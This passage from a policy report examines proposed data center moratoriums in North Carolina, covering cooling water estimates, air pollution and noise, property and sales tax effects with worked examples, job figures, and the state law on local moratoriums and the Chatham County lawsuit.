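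The term "closed-loop" can be misleading because some sites circulate water in a closed loop indoors but cool that loop with an evaporative tower outside. A rule requiring a closed loop saves little water unless it also limits evaporation.

### The campaign's figure for a 250-megawatt site

In her slides, Masri estimates that a 250-megawatt data center, the size she gives for the Rural Hall campus, would use 2.7 to 5 million gallons of water a day, but she doesn't show how she reached that range. At full load, such a site would use 6 million kilowatt-hours a day, so the range works out to 1.7 to 3.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. That much water would supply 6,750 to 12,500 households at the slides' estimate of 400 gallons a day each.

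Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 liters of water. A 250-megawatt site that ran at full power and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 2.4 million gallons a day. The low end of Masri's range is slightly higher, which is possible on a very hot day if the figure includes the water operators drain. To reach the high end, the site would have to drain more than half the water it took in, which would be very wasteful.

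The slides' water-use figures for a 100-megawatt site are even less consistent, ranging from 0.5 to 3 million gallons a day, or 0.8 to 4.7 liters per kilowatt-hour. The top of that range is about three times the most that evaporative cooling could use.

The best North Carolina evidence comes from Meta's data center in Forest City, which opened in 2012. It used 30 megawatts and about 4 million gallons of water in 2024, according to WFAE's *North Carolina data center developers are moving hyperscale projects forward at hyperspeed* (2026). That is about 11,000 gallons a day, as much as 27 households use. Town manager Janet Mason said the town was "shocked at how little water they used" and had hoped to sell the company more.

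Charlotte has a much larger site under construction near University Place. City staff told the council that the site could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026). This figure is a projection, although Axios' *What even is a data center?* (2026) reported that the site "uses" this much. The City of Charlotte lists the site's expected capacity as 300 to 500 megawatts.

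Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts US data centers' direct water consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. Data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on public water systems. The country uses about 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so data centers directly consume an average of roughly 0.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour they use.

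The table applies each rate to a 250-megawatt site at full load.

| Basis | Liters per kWh | Gallons a day at 250 MW | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masri's slides | 1.7–3.2 | 2.7–5 million | 6,750–12,500 |
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.5 | 2.4 million | 6,000 |
| Charlotte site, projected summer peak | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–1 million | 1,500–2,500 |
| US average | 0.4 | 0.6 million | 1,500 |
| Meta, Forest City, 2024 | 0.06 | 91,000 | 230 |

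The Forest City and national rates are averages over a year, and use on a hot day can be several times higher. Even at five times Forest City's average rate, a 250-megawatt data center would use less than half a million gallons a day. The Forest City site also predates the AI boom, and its rate would be higher if 30 megawatts was its peak demand rather than its average.

Masri's figure therefore appears to be at or above the worst case. For a site with some evaporative cooling, 0.6 to 1 million gallons on a hot day is a better guess, and a site without it could use far less. A million gallons a day would still be a serious demand on a small town's water plant, so a county board should ask for the cooling design before it debates the total.

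The Yadkin River could supply even the amount of water Masri estimates. That amount is 4.2 to 7.7 cubic feet per second (her slides mistakenly say per day), less than 1 percent of the river's flow at the Enon gauge in June. Pipes, treatment plants and small reservoirs are more likely to run short.

### Water used to generate the electricity

Generating a data center's electricity takes more water than cooling its servers, according to *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* (Hager, 2026). The Water Foundation cites an estimate that generating electricity for data centers took 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, at least 11 times what the data centers consumed directly. The 211 billion gallons work out to about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour.

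Saving water at a data center can increase water use at power plants. Suppose a data center saved 1 liter per kilowatt-hour by giving up evaporative cooling but needed 10 percent more electricity. At the national average rate of water use, power plants would use about 0.45 liters more, offsetting nearly half the saving. A town with a low reservoir might still prefer that exchange, since the power plant could be on a large river far away.

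Individual plants can differ greatly from the national average. By Eastman's figures, the two gas plants Duke Energy proposes on the Yadkin River would lose 200,000 gallons a day to evaporation. A 250-megawatt data center that relied entirely on evaporation for cooling could lose about 12 times as much.

### Withdrawal law and the 2026 drought

Emily Sutton, who directs the Haw River Assembly, writes in *Water, Power, Profit* (2026) that North Carolina is one of the few states without water withdrawal permits. Non-agricultural users must register if they take more than 100,000 gallons a day, but registration doesn't limit how much they take.

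The Division of Water Resources told Atwater that the state requires permits for large groundwater users only in 15 eastern counties, and that large users elsewhere must report their withdrawals. But Sutton told Atwater that industries don't have to disclose how much they take.

Most data centers would not be covered by these rules, because municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water, according to the Water Foundation. The town withdraws the water and registers, and the data center is one of its customers. A new permit law for river intakes would therefore limit the town's total withdrawal but not the data center's share of it. Even a 250-megawatt site with its own intake would fall just below the registration threshold on an average day if it used water at Forest City's rate.

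Masri's slides include proposed wording for Senate Bill 730 that would address this. Before approval, a developer would have to show through an independently verified study that the site would not impair other water uses in normal conditions, in drought or under a changed climate. The requirement would apply whether the site pumped its own water or bought it. As written, it would be hard to meet, because almost any large user could impair someone else's supply in a severe enough drought.

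The drought has made water use a more urgent issue. On 17 March, all 100 counties were in some level of drought, according to the state's drought council. An August flyer from NCEJN (2026) listed 97 counties in drought, including 72 in severe drought. Evaporative cooling uses the most water in hot weather, when reservoirs are often low and residents may face restrictions.

The effect of a data center on Greensboro's water supply would depend heavily on its size. Lake Townsend was about 16 inches low and Lake Brandt about 8 inches low, according to Masri's slides, which cite city reports. The city can also buy up to 7.83 million gallons a day from a regional authority. According to the slides, the first 20-megawatt phase of the east Greensboro data center would use at most an estimated 150,000 gallons a day, or about 2 percent of that maximum. If the site grew to 300 megawatts and relied entirely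 on evaporative cooling, it would need more than a third of the maximum.

### Three sources of air pollution

**Backup diesel generators** run during power failures and tests. They emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles that can lodge in the lungs, and this pollution can worsen asthma and heart disease. Federal rules have long limited testing and maintenance of emergency engines to 100 hours a year, but they set no limit during emergencies. A large campus may have dozens of engines, and people next door would be closest to the exhaust if a storm cut power for several days.

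A data center in Charlotte needs an air quality permit from Mecklenburg County. In most other counties, the state's Division of Air Quality issues these permits. A permit limits emissions but doesn't show how much pollution reaches nearby homes. There appear to be no published air measurements from the edge of a data center site in North Carolina.

**On-site gas turbines**, unlike emergency engines, can run all year. Many data centers rely on gas generation for routine operations, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization. In Stokes County, Project Delta would use generators that can run on diesel or methane, an attorney for its opponents told Atwater. Proposals to have data centers supply their own power could make on-site gas plants more common, although companies could also use solar panels and batteries.

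Distant power plants probably do the most harm overall, because they supply most of the electricity. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a model to trace data centers' demand through the connected power grid to the plants that met it, and to simulate how the atmosphere carried and changed the pollution. They estimated that this pollution caused 650 premature deaths in 2023, 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone, according to Edwards (2026), in *Data centers linked to hundreds of premature US deaths*.

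Data centers accounted for 5.3 percent of deaths linked to US electricity but only 3.8 percent of generation, so the plants that served them were more harmful than average per unit of power. Virginia and Texas had the largest data center loads, but Nebraska and Iowa had some of the highest death rates. MIT Climate Portal's *Study reveals data centers’ long-distance damage to air quality* quotes one of the researchers, Noelle Selin, warning that people who live far from a data center may be affected too.

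The 650 deaths are a model estimate, and nobody could identify the individual people. Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a separate study's high-growth projection of about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms by 2028. That projection is twice the MIT estimate but at least consistent with it, since *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* projects that data centers' share of US electricity will rise from 4.4 percent to between 6.7 and 12 percent over the period.

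The MIT result suggests that a North Carolina county may do little to protect its air by refusing a data center, because much the same power plants would run if the campus opened two counties away. A statewide pause would do more, but some of the pollution that North Carolinians breathe would still come from power plants in other states.

### Noise

Cooling fans and chillers make noise day and night. Generators add to it during tests, and on-site turbines would add to it continuously. Construction is a separate problem that can last for years. Montes Lara (2026) reported in *What happens when a data center moves into your backyard?* that residents near a data center under construction in Conover complained of dust and noise.

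An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud, and ten identical machines together are 10 decibels louder than one. In the open, sound from a single small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, but close to a long row of fans it falls by only about 3.

The NCEJN flyer gives the noise of data center cooling systems as 85 to 95 decibels but doesn't give a distance, so readers can't tell what a neighbor would hear. The table uses the middle of the range, 90 decibels, and shows how much the noise level at a neighbor's property depends on where someone took the reading. The distances match setbacks in local rules: Guilford's draft minimum, its minimum next to homes, and the quarter mile that Pitt and Madison counties require.

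| Distance from the source | If it was 90 decibels at 10 feet | If it was 90 decibels at 50 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 70 | 84 |
| 500 feet | 56 | 70 |
| 1,320 feet | 48 | 62 |

In the first case, the noise at a house 500 feet away would be under 60 decibels, the limit in Guilford's draft. In the second, the noise would still be above that limit at a house a quarter mile away. Walls and hills would lower these noise levels, and additional machines would raise them.

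A decibel limit can also allow the noise that bothers people most. Low-pitched sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound, but the scale most ordinances use gives it less weight. A site could comply while its steady hum kept someone awake. Charlotte is considering changing its noise ordinance to address this. The NCEJN flyer also warns of infrasound, which is too low to hear, but any effect would depend on its strength.

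Evidence from operating sites is mostly testimony. Crystal Cavalier-Keck, who leads an Indigenous environmental group, told Atwater that people living near a data center in Georgia described constant stress and broken sleep. Their accounts are a good reason to take measurements, but they can't show how far a new site should be from homes. Charlotte's staff caution that noise varies with a facility's design and surroundings.

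Measurements near North Carolina's data centers, of which there are about 100, also appear to be missing. Guilford's planners could take readings outside the Lumen data center in Greensboro for a few nights before settling on 60 decibels. They would need to adjust the results for a hyperscale campus, which would have many more machines, but they would have a local figure to start from.

### The World Resources Institute study for Charlotte

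Charlotte tried to fill some of these gaps during its pause. The World Resources Institute worked with the city on a report that outlines the known impacts of data centers and how other local governments are responding. According to the City of Charlotte, the report assesses some environmental impacts specific to Charlotte but makes no direct recommendations for the city's rules. The city's account of the report gives no findings and mentions no new measurements of water, air or noise.

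As described, the study is mainly a review of existing knowledge. It can show Charlotte which rules other cities have tried, but it can't replace measurements at a local site. In June, the city had planned for an environmental consultant to do independent research and make recommendations. It now plans to hire a consultant to work out detailed requirements and policy language.

In August, staff gave the council committee a list of environmental effects, which they did not attribute to the institute. Besides effects on water and noise, they noted that waste heat and heat-absorbing campuses can measurably raise nearby temperatures. By late September, the city wanted more time to review the institute's research and study cooling standards, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026).

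### What local rules can limit

The August slides also list what Charlotte's staff think the city can and can't do. The table combines that list with the state's role in water withdrawals and power plants.

| Harm | What a city or county can do | What needs state or federal action |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Set and enforce decibel limits, require setbacks and noise plans | Little, unless the state wants a uniform limit |
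| Water use | Study large users' demand, require conservation plans, charge developers for upgrades | Mandating a type of cooling, limiting withdrawals |
| Exhaust at the site | Require an air quality assessment with the application | Changing emission standards |
| Distant power plants | Decline or delay the data center | Approving plants and limiting their emissions |

Local governments have the most control over noise, but enforcing a limit takes staff and equipment. Charlotte would probably need outside experts to review developers' noise and water plans. A small county would need them more but be less able to afford them, unless it charged the developer.

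Local governments' power to regulate cooling is the least settled. Charlotte's staff believe the building code stops the city from requiring a particular cooling system, yet Randolph County now requires closed-loop cooling. Randolph may be able to do this because every data center there needs conditional zoning, which lets a developer agree to conditions the county couldn't otherwise impose. If a developer refused the requirement and sued, a court might have to decide whether it was valid.

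A city that owns its water system may still be unable to limit data centers' water use. Charlotte's task force heard in August that legal constraints prevent the city from doing so, according to Govly's summary of the meeting, *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026). Some data centers there cool with reclaimed water (treated wastewater), and the city could encourage others to do the same. That would save drinking water in a drought, although water that evaporates from a cooling tower would no longer return to the river.

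## Jobs, tax revenue and tax breaks

Most of what a county gains from a data center is property tax. The county taxes the land, the buildings and the equipment inside, which can be worth more than the buildings. NAIOP Charlotte's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026), a summary by a commercial real estate group, puts a data center's assessed value at ten times that of an e-commerce warehouse on the same parcel.

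Servers lose value much faster than the buildings that house them. In a memo that the Governor's Office published in April, the North Carolina Commerce Department assumes that operators replace computer equipment every 5.5 years, power equipment every 10 and cooling equipment every 20. A county's tax revenue from a data center therefore falls as the servers age and recovers when the owner buys new ones.

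Counties often return part of a data center's property tax as a cash grant. The state also exempts data centers from sales tax on their equipment. That costs local governments money too, because they typically receive about 2.25 percentage points of the 7 percent tax, as Laissle reported.

### Ten years of tax on a $1 billion site

Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data center in Guilford County. The property tax rate there is 78.95 cents per $100 of value, according to Guilford County's *Board of Commissioners Adopts Balanced Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). The land and buildings, including cooling and power equipment, are worth $400 million and keep their value. The servers cost $600 million and lose 18 percent of their original cost each year, roughly matching a 5.5-year life. The company replaces them all at the same price at the start of year 7.

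The last column applies the terms of the grants that Richmond County promised Amazon, which return 50 percent of the tax on buildings and 65 percent of the tax on equipment. Guilford has not offered these terms.

| Year | Value of servers | Full county tax | Tax kept after grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $7.9 million | $3.2 million |
| 4 | $276 million | $5.3 million | $2.3 million |
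| 6 | $60 million | $3.6 million | $1.7 million |
| 7 | $600 million | $7.9 million | $3.2 million |
| 10 | $276 million | $5.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Ten-year total | | $61.0 million | $26.1 million |

If the owner never replaced the servers, the totals would be $47.2 million and $21.3 million.

After the grants, the county would keep an average of $2.6 million a year. That would pay for about 33 paramedics, if each costs $80,000 in pay and benefits, but it is 0.3 percent of Guilford's $889 million general fund. The same site would matter more in a small county. Caldwell County's *2025-2026 Budget Ordinance* sets a lower property tax rate of 49.75 cents and a general fund of $105 million. Without grants, the site would pay Caldwell an average of $3.8 million a year, or 3.7 percent of that fund.

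The sales tax exemption could cancel out much of the gain. At a local sales tax rate of 2.25 percent, local governments would forgo $13.5 million each time the company bought $600 million of servers, or $27 million for two such purchases over the ten years. That is slightly more than the county would keep in property tax after the grants. This comparison is fair only if the company would have come without the exemption, and the lost sales tax might not all have gone to Guilford.

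### Apple in Maiden and Google in Lenoir

Apple agreed in 2009 to invest $1 billion in a data center in Maiden, a small town in Catawba County, and to create 50 jobs. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, values the tax breaks at $320.7 million in its *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*. About $20.7 million of that was local property tax over ten years. The rest was state income tax that Apple would save if it stayed for 30 years. The total comes to $6.4 million per required job.

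Elmer-DeWitt (2010) reported that the site could create about 300 temporary construction jobs and up to 100 permanent ones, in a county with 15 percent unemployment. WRAL TechWire later reported 400 jobs, a count that may include contractors. That figure would reduce the subsidy to about $800,000 per job.

Apple also became the county's largest taxpayer, and a county commissioner told WRAL TechWire that the company had added $1.12 billion to the tax base. At Catawba County's 2025–26 rate of 57.5 cents, full tax on that amount would be $6.4 million a year. But the 2009 deal returned half the tax on buildings and 85 percent of the tax on equipment. If the deal covered all of Apple's property, the county kept between $1 million and $3.2 million a year.

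Maiden has visibly benefited from Apple's investment. The town built a new town hall, built a fire station on land Apple donated, and lowered its tax rate, according to UNC Media Hub. Apple is now spending another $175 million on an expansion, according to Baxtel (UNC Media Hub's figure of $175 billion is a mistake). In 2021 the county extended Apple's 50 percent tax rebate for another 20 years in return for about $448 million of investment.

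Google built its data center in Lenoir, in Caldwell County, in 2007 and announced a $1 billion expansion in 2026, according to Carolina Public Press. This is good evidence that a data center can stay and grow for almost two decades. Carolina Public Press gives no figures for the site's jobs or taxes, so Lenoir is weaker evidence than Maiden of what a county gets in return. If the expansion were taxed at full value, with no grants, Caldwell would collect about $5 million from it in the first year, equal to 9 percent of the county's current property tax revenue.

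### Amazon in Richmond County

In June 2025, Amazon said it would invest $10 billion in Richmond County and create at least 500 jobs, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The county is among the most economically distressed in the state, according to Axios' *Amazon to invest $10 billion into AI data centers in North Carolina* (2025).

The county's agreement requires Amazon to spend only $1 billion and create only 50 full-time jobs, including contractors, by 2030, according to Inside Climate News' *Inside the Secretive Deal for a $10 Billion Data Center*. Amazon could create 450 fewer jobs than it announced and still receive the grants. The grants run for 20 years and apply to each of the 20 planned buildings, according to Carolina Journal's *Amazon plans $10B AI data center in Richmond County*.

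Residents had little chance to question these terms. The county held the required hearings on the rezoning and land sales, but no public document mentioned a data center, and nobody from the public spoke. Even the commissioners did not know the company's name when they approved the grants. The county manager told them afterward that the next day's announcement would let them "finally figure out who those guys are." In October 2026, Amazon said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with government agencies and start a $1 billion community investment program, according to WSOC-TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026).

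Construction began in autumn 2025. A photograph published in September 2026 in *Many Richmond County residents are already sick* (Guajardo, 2026) shows one large concrete building and the steel frame of another. The state's environmental agency issued air permits for the site's generators on 28 August (NCDEQ, 2026). Amazon plans to build for about seven years, so the site isn't obviously behind schedule.

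Most of the work so far is temporary. At a job fair covered in WSOC-TV's *‘Slim pickings’*, Amazon and its subcontractors had about 2,000 temporary jobs to fill, 60 percent of them electrical. Amazon still planned 500 permanent positions, but there appears to be no published count of permanent hires, and it is too early to expect many.

Fire protection is a more immediate gain. Amazon agreed to pay for a fire station, two trucks and the firefighters' salaries for the first two years, according to WSOC-TV's *Construction begins on $10B Amazon project in Richmond County*. The local fire chief expected response times in that area to fall by at least six or seven minutes. About 900 people live near enough to benefit. After two years, local governments will presumably have to pay the firefighters.

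County leaders also expect the project to triple the tax base, but at the same tax rate, property tax revenue would rise by only 70 to 100 percent because the county would keep half the tax on the buildings and 35 percent of the tax on the equipment. The county would then depend heavily on taxes from one company's servers, which lose value quickly.

### The state's sales tax exemptions

North Carolina first exempted data centers from some sales taxes in 2006, when it was trying to attract large technology companies. By early 2026 the exemptions covered:

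- servers, storage, networking equipment and software
- substations, generators, transformers, batteries and other power equipment
- chillers, cooling towers, pumps and other cooling equipment
- electricity

A data center qualifies under the main rules only if its owners or tenants invest at least $75 million within five years. The site must also provide health insurance to full-time employees and meet a wage standard, which doesn't apply in the poorest counties. North Carolina sets no minimum number of jobs, while Virginia requires 50 new jobs for its exemption and Illinois requires 20.

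Companies don't report how much they save on equipment, so the Commerce Department estimated the cost from industry data. It assumed that every data center in the state qualifies.

| Exemption | Existing sites, about 800 MW | Planned sites, if all 6,300 MW are built | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $20 million a year | $160 million a year | Repealed in 2026 |
| Replacement equipment | $25–37 million a year | $205–308 million a year | In force |
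| Equipment for new sites | Not estimated | $1.5–2.3 billion during construction | In force |

Tax exemptions for existing data centers cost roughly $50 million a year, far more than the $4 million that legislative staff estimated in 2015. The figures for planned sites are much less certain because many of those projects may never be built.

Governor Stein's plan to phase out the exemptions would have started with electricity, according to WFDD (2026). The three primary sponsors of House Bill 1189 wanted to repeal all of them at once through a separate bill, *Protect Taxpayers and Consumers* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). Lawmakers used the state budget to repeal only the electricity exemption. Carolina Journal reported that the change should bring the General Fund $21.4 million in 2026–27.

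The repeal applies to billing periods that start on or after 6 August 2026, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). Data centers must now report the tax they pay on electricity every quarter, so the state will have a record of what they spend on power. The first reports were due on 30 October. EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026) confirms that the equipment exemptions, which are worth more, remain in place.

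The industry argues that the exemptions encourage companies to replace servers more often, according to WHQR's *Gov. Stein asks energy task force to consider overhaul or elimination* (2026). That would raise a county's property tax revenue, as the new servers do in year 7 of the example. But a study for Georgia's state auditors found that 70 percent of data centers there would have been built without exemptions, according to a second memo from the North Carolina Office of the Governor. If the same is true in North Carolina, most of the sales tax was lost on data centers that would have been built anyway.

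### Revenue and jobs on the record

In a joint statement with three of its municipalities, Catawba County (2026) made a good case for the revenue, arguing that data centers bring a lot of taxable property but few new schoolchildren, commuters or calls to the police and fire departments. A housing development of the same value would bring children who need classrooms and teachers. The county can instead spend a data center's taxes on schools, firefighters and paramedics for current residents.

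County manager Mary Furtado told UNC Media Hub that the small number of jobs at data centers can be an advantage, since existing employers don't have to compete for workers. That makes sense in a county with many factories, but it is less reassuring in Richmond County, which has lost nearly 5,000 people in 14 years.

Opponents reply that data centers create few jobs and that companies exaggerate the number. An online petition, *Stop Data Centers in Cumberland County*, says a developer called ESS promised 500 permanent jobs but planned for only 69 in its own documents, many of them in security or cleaning. The governor's office also says a data center usually brings far fewer jobs than a factory with a similar investment or electricity demand.

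The companies have also promised few jobs relative to their investments. Apple's deal required 50 jobs for $1 billion. Catawba County (2022) reports that Microsoft promised at least 50 for its $1 billion plan there. Amazon's plan has the same ratio, with 500 jobs for $10 billion. The 400 jobs reported at Maiden suggest that a site can employ far more people than its minimum, but that is only one site.

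Larger job figures usually include people who don't work at a data center. Microsoft (2026) now projects 725 local jobs in Catawba County by 2028, more than 14 times its original minimum, but this figure probably includes jobs at suppliers and other businesses. A PwC report for the Data Center Coalition found that the industry "supported" 87,380 jobs in North Carolina in 2023. Across about 100 data centers, that would average nearly 900 jobs each, more than twice the number reported at Apple's campus.

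The same report credited the industry with $939 million in state and local taxes. At Guilford's property tax rate, a company would need about $119 billion of property to owe that much, so much of the total must come from other taxes, probably including those that workers and suppliers pay. County commissioners would learn more from Catawba's tax records than from either statewide total.

### What a two-year delay would cost

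In the Guilford example, opening two years late would reduce the county's revenue over the next decade by about $11.5 million, or $5 million with the grants. If the developer left for good, the county would lose $61 million, or $26 million with the grants, unless another business used the land. With the grants and a one-in-four chance that the developer left, the expected loss would be about $10 million.

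Person County, which hopes for a Microsoft project, has the most obvious reason to worry about a moratorium. Stokes County would too if Project Delta's developer reapplied. A delay would also postpone construction jobs, which far outnumber the permanent ones, but it would do little harm if the project was waiting for electricity anyway.

Surry and Alamance counties had no proposals pending, so they gave up no definite revenue. They could still lose revenue if a developer would have come during the pause, or if the pause does the kind of lasting harm to investor confidence that the state Chamber fears.

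A county could also end up with more tax revenue if it used the delay to get better terms. In the example, eight years of full tax would bring in $49.5 million, compared with $26.1 million from ten years with Amazon's grants. Microsoft has already agreed to pay tax on the full value of its Catawba sites, and local officials are amending their agreements to match. A county can refuse to offer grants even without a moratorium, but its board may find that hard to do alone while competing with neighboring counties for a project.

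## Who has the legal power to impose a pause

The General Assembly lets counties and cities in North Carolina pause data centers. In 2005 it expressly authorized local moratoriums on development and attached conditions, according to the UNC School of Government. Those conditions, now in section 160D-107 of the General Statutes, apply only to local governments, so the legislature could pass a statewide pause without meeting them. Governor Stein probably couldn't order a two-year pause on his own.

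### What a county has to do

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets a local government suspend development approvals, such as zoning and building permits. A local board never has to grant a rezoning, so a moratorium matters most on land where the zoning already allows a data center.

The ordinance must contain four written statements. The table shows how Gates County's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Development Approvals for Data Centers* handles them. Gates is a rural county of about 10,000 people on the Virginia border.

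| Required statement | Gates County's text |
|---|---|
| The problem, and why other measures would not solve it | Inquiries about data centers and cryptocurrency mines are increasing. Existing permits and quick zoning amendments lack noise limits, setbacks and utility standards |
| The approvals on hold, and how stopping them would help | Special use permits, rezonings, most building permits and any other approval, while staff write standards |
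| An end date, and why the pause must last that long | One year, with the exact dates left blank |
| The work planned, with a schedule | Months 1–4, study; months 4–6, draft rules; months 6–10, workshops; months 10–12, hearings and a possible vote |

The Gates County ordinance covers alternatives well, naming two and giving a reason for rejecting them. Its justification for the moratorium's length is weaker, consisting only of the statement that "the stated duration is reasonably necessary to address the identified problems." The county would therefore have to rely on its schedule to justify a one-year moratorium. The board would also have to fill in the end date for the ordinance to comply.

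Electricity use is first on the county's list of problems, but it may be the hardest to defend as a reason for a pause. A moratorium has to help solve the problem that prompted it, and a county can't set electricity rates or decide who gets power. Noise and distance from homes are safer grounds, since the county can write rules on both.

**Notice and hearing.** A board can adopt a moratorium of up to 60 days after one hearing, with notice published at least seven days before. A longer moratorium, or an extension that takes the total past 60 days, requires two published notices, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing. The lighter notice requirement may be why Surry County and Hillsborough both started with exactly 60 days. A board can skip these steps if there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, but a possible data center application is unlikely to qualify.

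State law sets no maximum length for a moratorium, but a moratorium must be reasonable and can't last longer than the county needs to resolve the problem. In a 2008 School of Government survey, most moratoriums were short, typically six months.

The North Carolina Environmental Justice Network's timetable has nearly the same steps as Gates County's, in the same order, but takes 32 months instead of 12. A county that adopted it might have to explain to a judge why it needed almost three times as long as Gates. Surry and Yadkin counties could face a similar question about their two-year pauses.

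**Exempt projects.** Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a moratorium doesn't apply to:

- a project with a valid building permit
- a project whose special use permit application the government has accepted as complete
- a project with an approved site-specific vesting plan, which locks in the current rules for a particular site
- a project on which the developer has already spent substantial sums, relying in good faith on a valid approval
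- a plan for dividing land into lots that the government accepted for review before it called the hearing

Several of these exemptions protect vested rights, meaning a developer's right to finish a project under the rules in force when officials approved it. Gates County's ordinance exempts only projects that already have approval. A developer whose complete special use permit application is still pending would have to rely on the state law.

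A developer who files any other complete application before the moratorium starts may have to wait, but can choose between the old and new rules once processing resumes. A pause therefore delays that project without necessarily holding it to stricter standards. Lee County officials said no moratorium could stop a data center project already under way, according to Sandhills News' *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center* (2026).

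A board can extend a moratorium only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised and shows that new facts justify more time. Under Charlotte's original schedule, staff were to propose any code changes by 5 November 2026. On 26 October the council extended the pause to as late as 18 October 2027, about 16 months in total. The city now plans to work out the policy language during the extension.

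A developer could argue that Charlotte hadn't completed its own plan. The city could reply that it had done what was feasible and had learned new facts from the World Resources Institute's research. Greensboro would face the same test if it adopted the six-month extension proposed in December.

Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and judges must give the case priority. In *Hit the Pause Button*, a guide for local officials, Lovelady (2023) notes that the local government has to show that it complied with the law. Careful records therefore matter. The Alamance News reported that Kelly Allen, who chairs Alamance County's commissioners, said the board didn't want a judge to undo its decision.

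### Rural Hall and Forsyth County

A town can suspend only the approvals it issues, and Rural Hall issues no land-use approvals. It could try to set up its own zoning, but it would need an ordinance and staff to administer it. The town could hardly have done that before the county voted on the Drox campus.

Forsyth County has zoning power. Dan Besse, a county commissioner, drafted a proposal for a 180-day pause on large data centers, during which the county would review possible safeguards. The proposal did not have enough support even to reach a public hearing, according to Montgomery's *Forsyth rejects data-center moratorium; Besse’s draft details proposed safeguards* (2026). Laissle reported that the county attorney had raised concerns about potential legal challenges.

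Forsyth's zoning is more likely to have been the main problem than the length of the pause, since 180 days is typical for North Carolina. Many of the county's nonresidential districts allow data centers by right, so a pause would suspend a use that landowners are already allowed. County staff had also warned that state law limits attempts to tighten those rules without the owners' consent, Montgomery reported in September.

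### The limit on down-zoning

*Chapter 160D*, North Carolina's planning law, requires a local government to get written consent from every affected owner before down-zoning land, which means removing a permitted use or lowering the density allowed. Until December 2024, a county could down-zone without consent if the county itself had proposed the change, but lawmakers then removed that exception.

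The consent rule could defeat the purpose of a pause. Forsyth might spend six months writing standards and then be unable to apply some of them to land where developers can already build. Guilford's draft rules would apply in districts with 238 properties. If data centers are already allowed there and the draft counts as down-zoning, the county would need every owner's consent.

It is not fully settled which data center rules count as down-zoning. A noise limit leaves the permitted use in place. A new special use permit requirement is harder to classify, because an owner who meets the standards can still build. Randolph County's conditional zoning rule looks more likely to count as down-zoning, because the commissioners could refuse a data center on land that previously allowed one by right.

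### The Chatham County lawsuit

Eco TIP West owns an industrial site of more than 400 acres near Moncure, in Chatham County. It planned a data center of about 750 megawatts that would include cryptocurrency mining and be larger than Charlotte's two approved campuses combined. Its *Complaint* (2026) gives the company's side of what happened.

On 29 October 2025, the company needed proof of its zoning by 5:30 p.m. to keep its place in Duke Energy's queue for power. The county issued a zoning interpretation that day. The next day, the planning director confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed "data processing, hosting, and related services" by right, because public water and sewer were available.

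On 20 January 2026, the county commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. The county manager told them it would affect no active applications or projects and suggested six to eight months, but the commissioners preferred a year. At the hearing on 11 February, the company said it had already spent more than $11 million. The commissioners unanimously adopted the one-year moratorium that night, without discussing the company's request for an exemption.

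The company sued on 23 April. It made these main claims:

- **The ordinance was invalid.** It said only that the county had "looked at alternative solutions to a moratorium but found none." It also paused "development regulations" when state law allows a pause on development approvals.
- **The moratorium was an illegal down-zoning.**
- **The project was exempt.** The company said the county's letters and its own spending had given it a vested right.
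- **The old rules applied.** The company had a site plan application pending, which it said allowed it to choose them.
- **The county owed money.** The company asked for damages for violations of its constitutional rights, and for attorney's fees.

The county's statement on alternatives looks weak compared with the one from Gates, which listed specific measures and explained why they were inadequate. The down-zoning claim is harder to accept, because if every pause on a permitted use were down-zoning, a county would need owners' consent for the kind of moratorium that section 160D-107 allows.

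The company's vested-rights claim depended on what it had relied on when it spent the money. It began spending on the project as early as 2022, three years before the zoning letters, but said it had also relied on earlier county and state permits. The letters didn't mention cryptocurrency mining, which the moratorium treats as a separate land use, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).

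Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium* describes the pause as time to study impacts and standards "before any projects are permitted." Eco TIP West argued that its project already had a permit.

A state judge has since exempted the developer from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. An exemption for one company would leave the pause in place for other developers until February 2027. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind courts in other counties, but developers with written zoning approval and large expenses will probably cite it.

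The pause itself might not have delayed the project much. Duke expected to have power for it between 2028 and 2030, at least ten months after the moratorium was due to end. Stricter rules adopted during the pause were a bigger threat to the company.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer may be able to refile.

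Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium and adopted a checklist for developers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Shane Brassell, the county's top elected official, believed the checklist was easier to defend legally. Texas counties generally lack zoning power, so a North Carolina county that follows section 160D-107 has a stronger legal basis for a moratorium.

### What a statewide law could avoid

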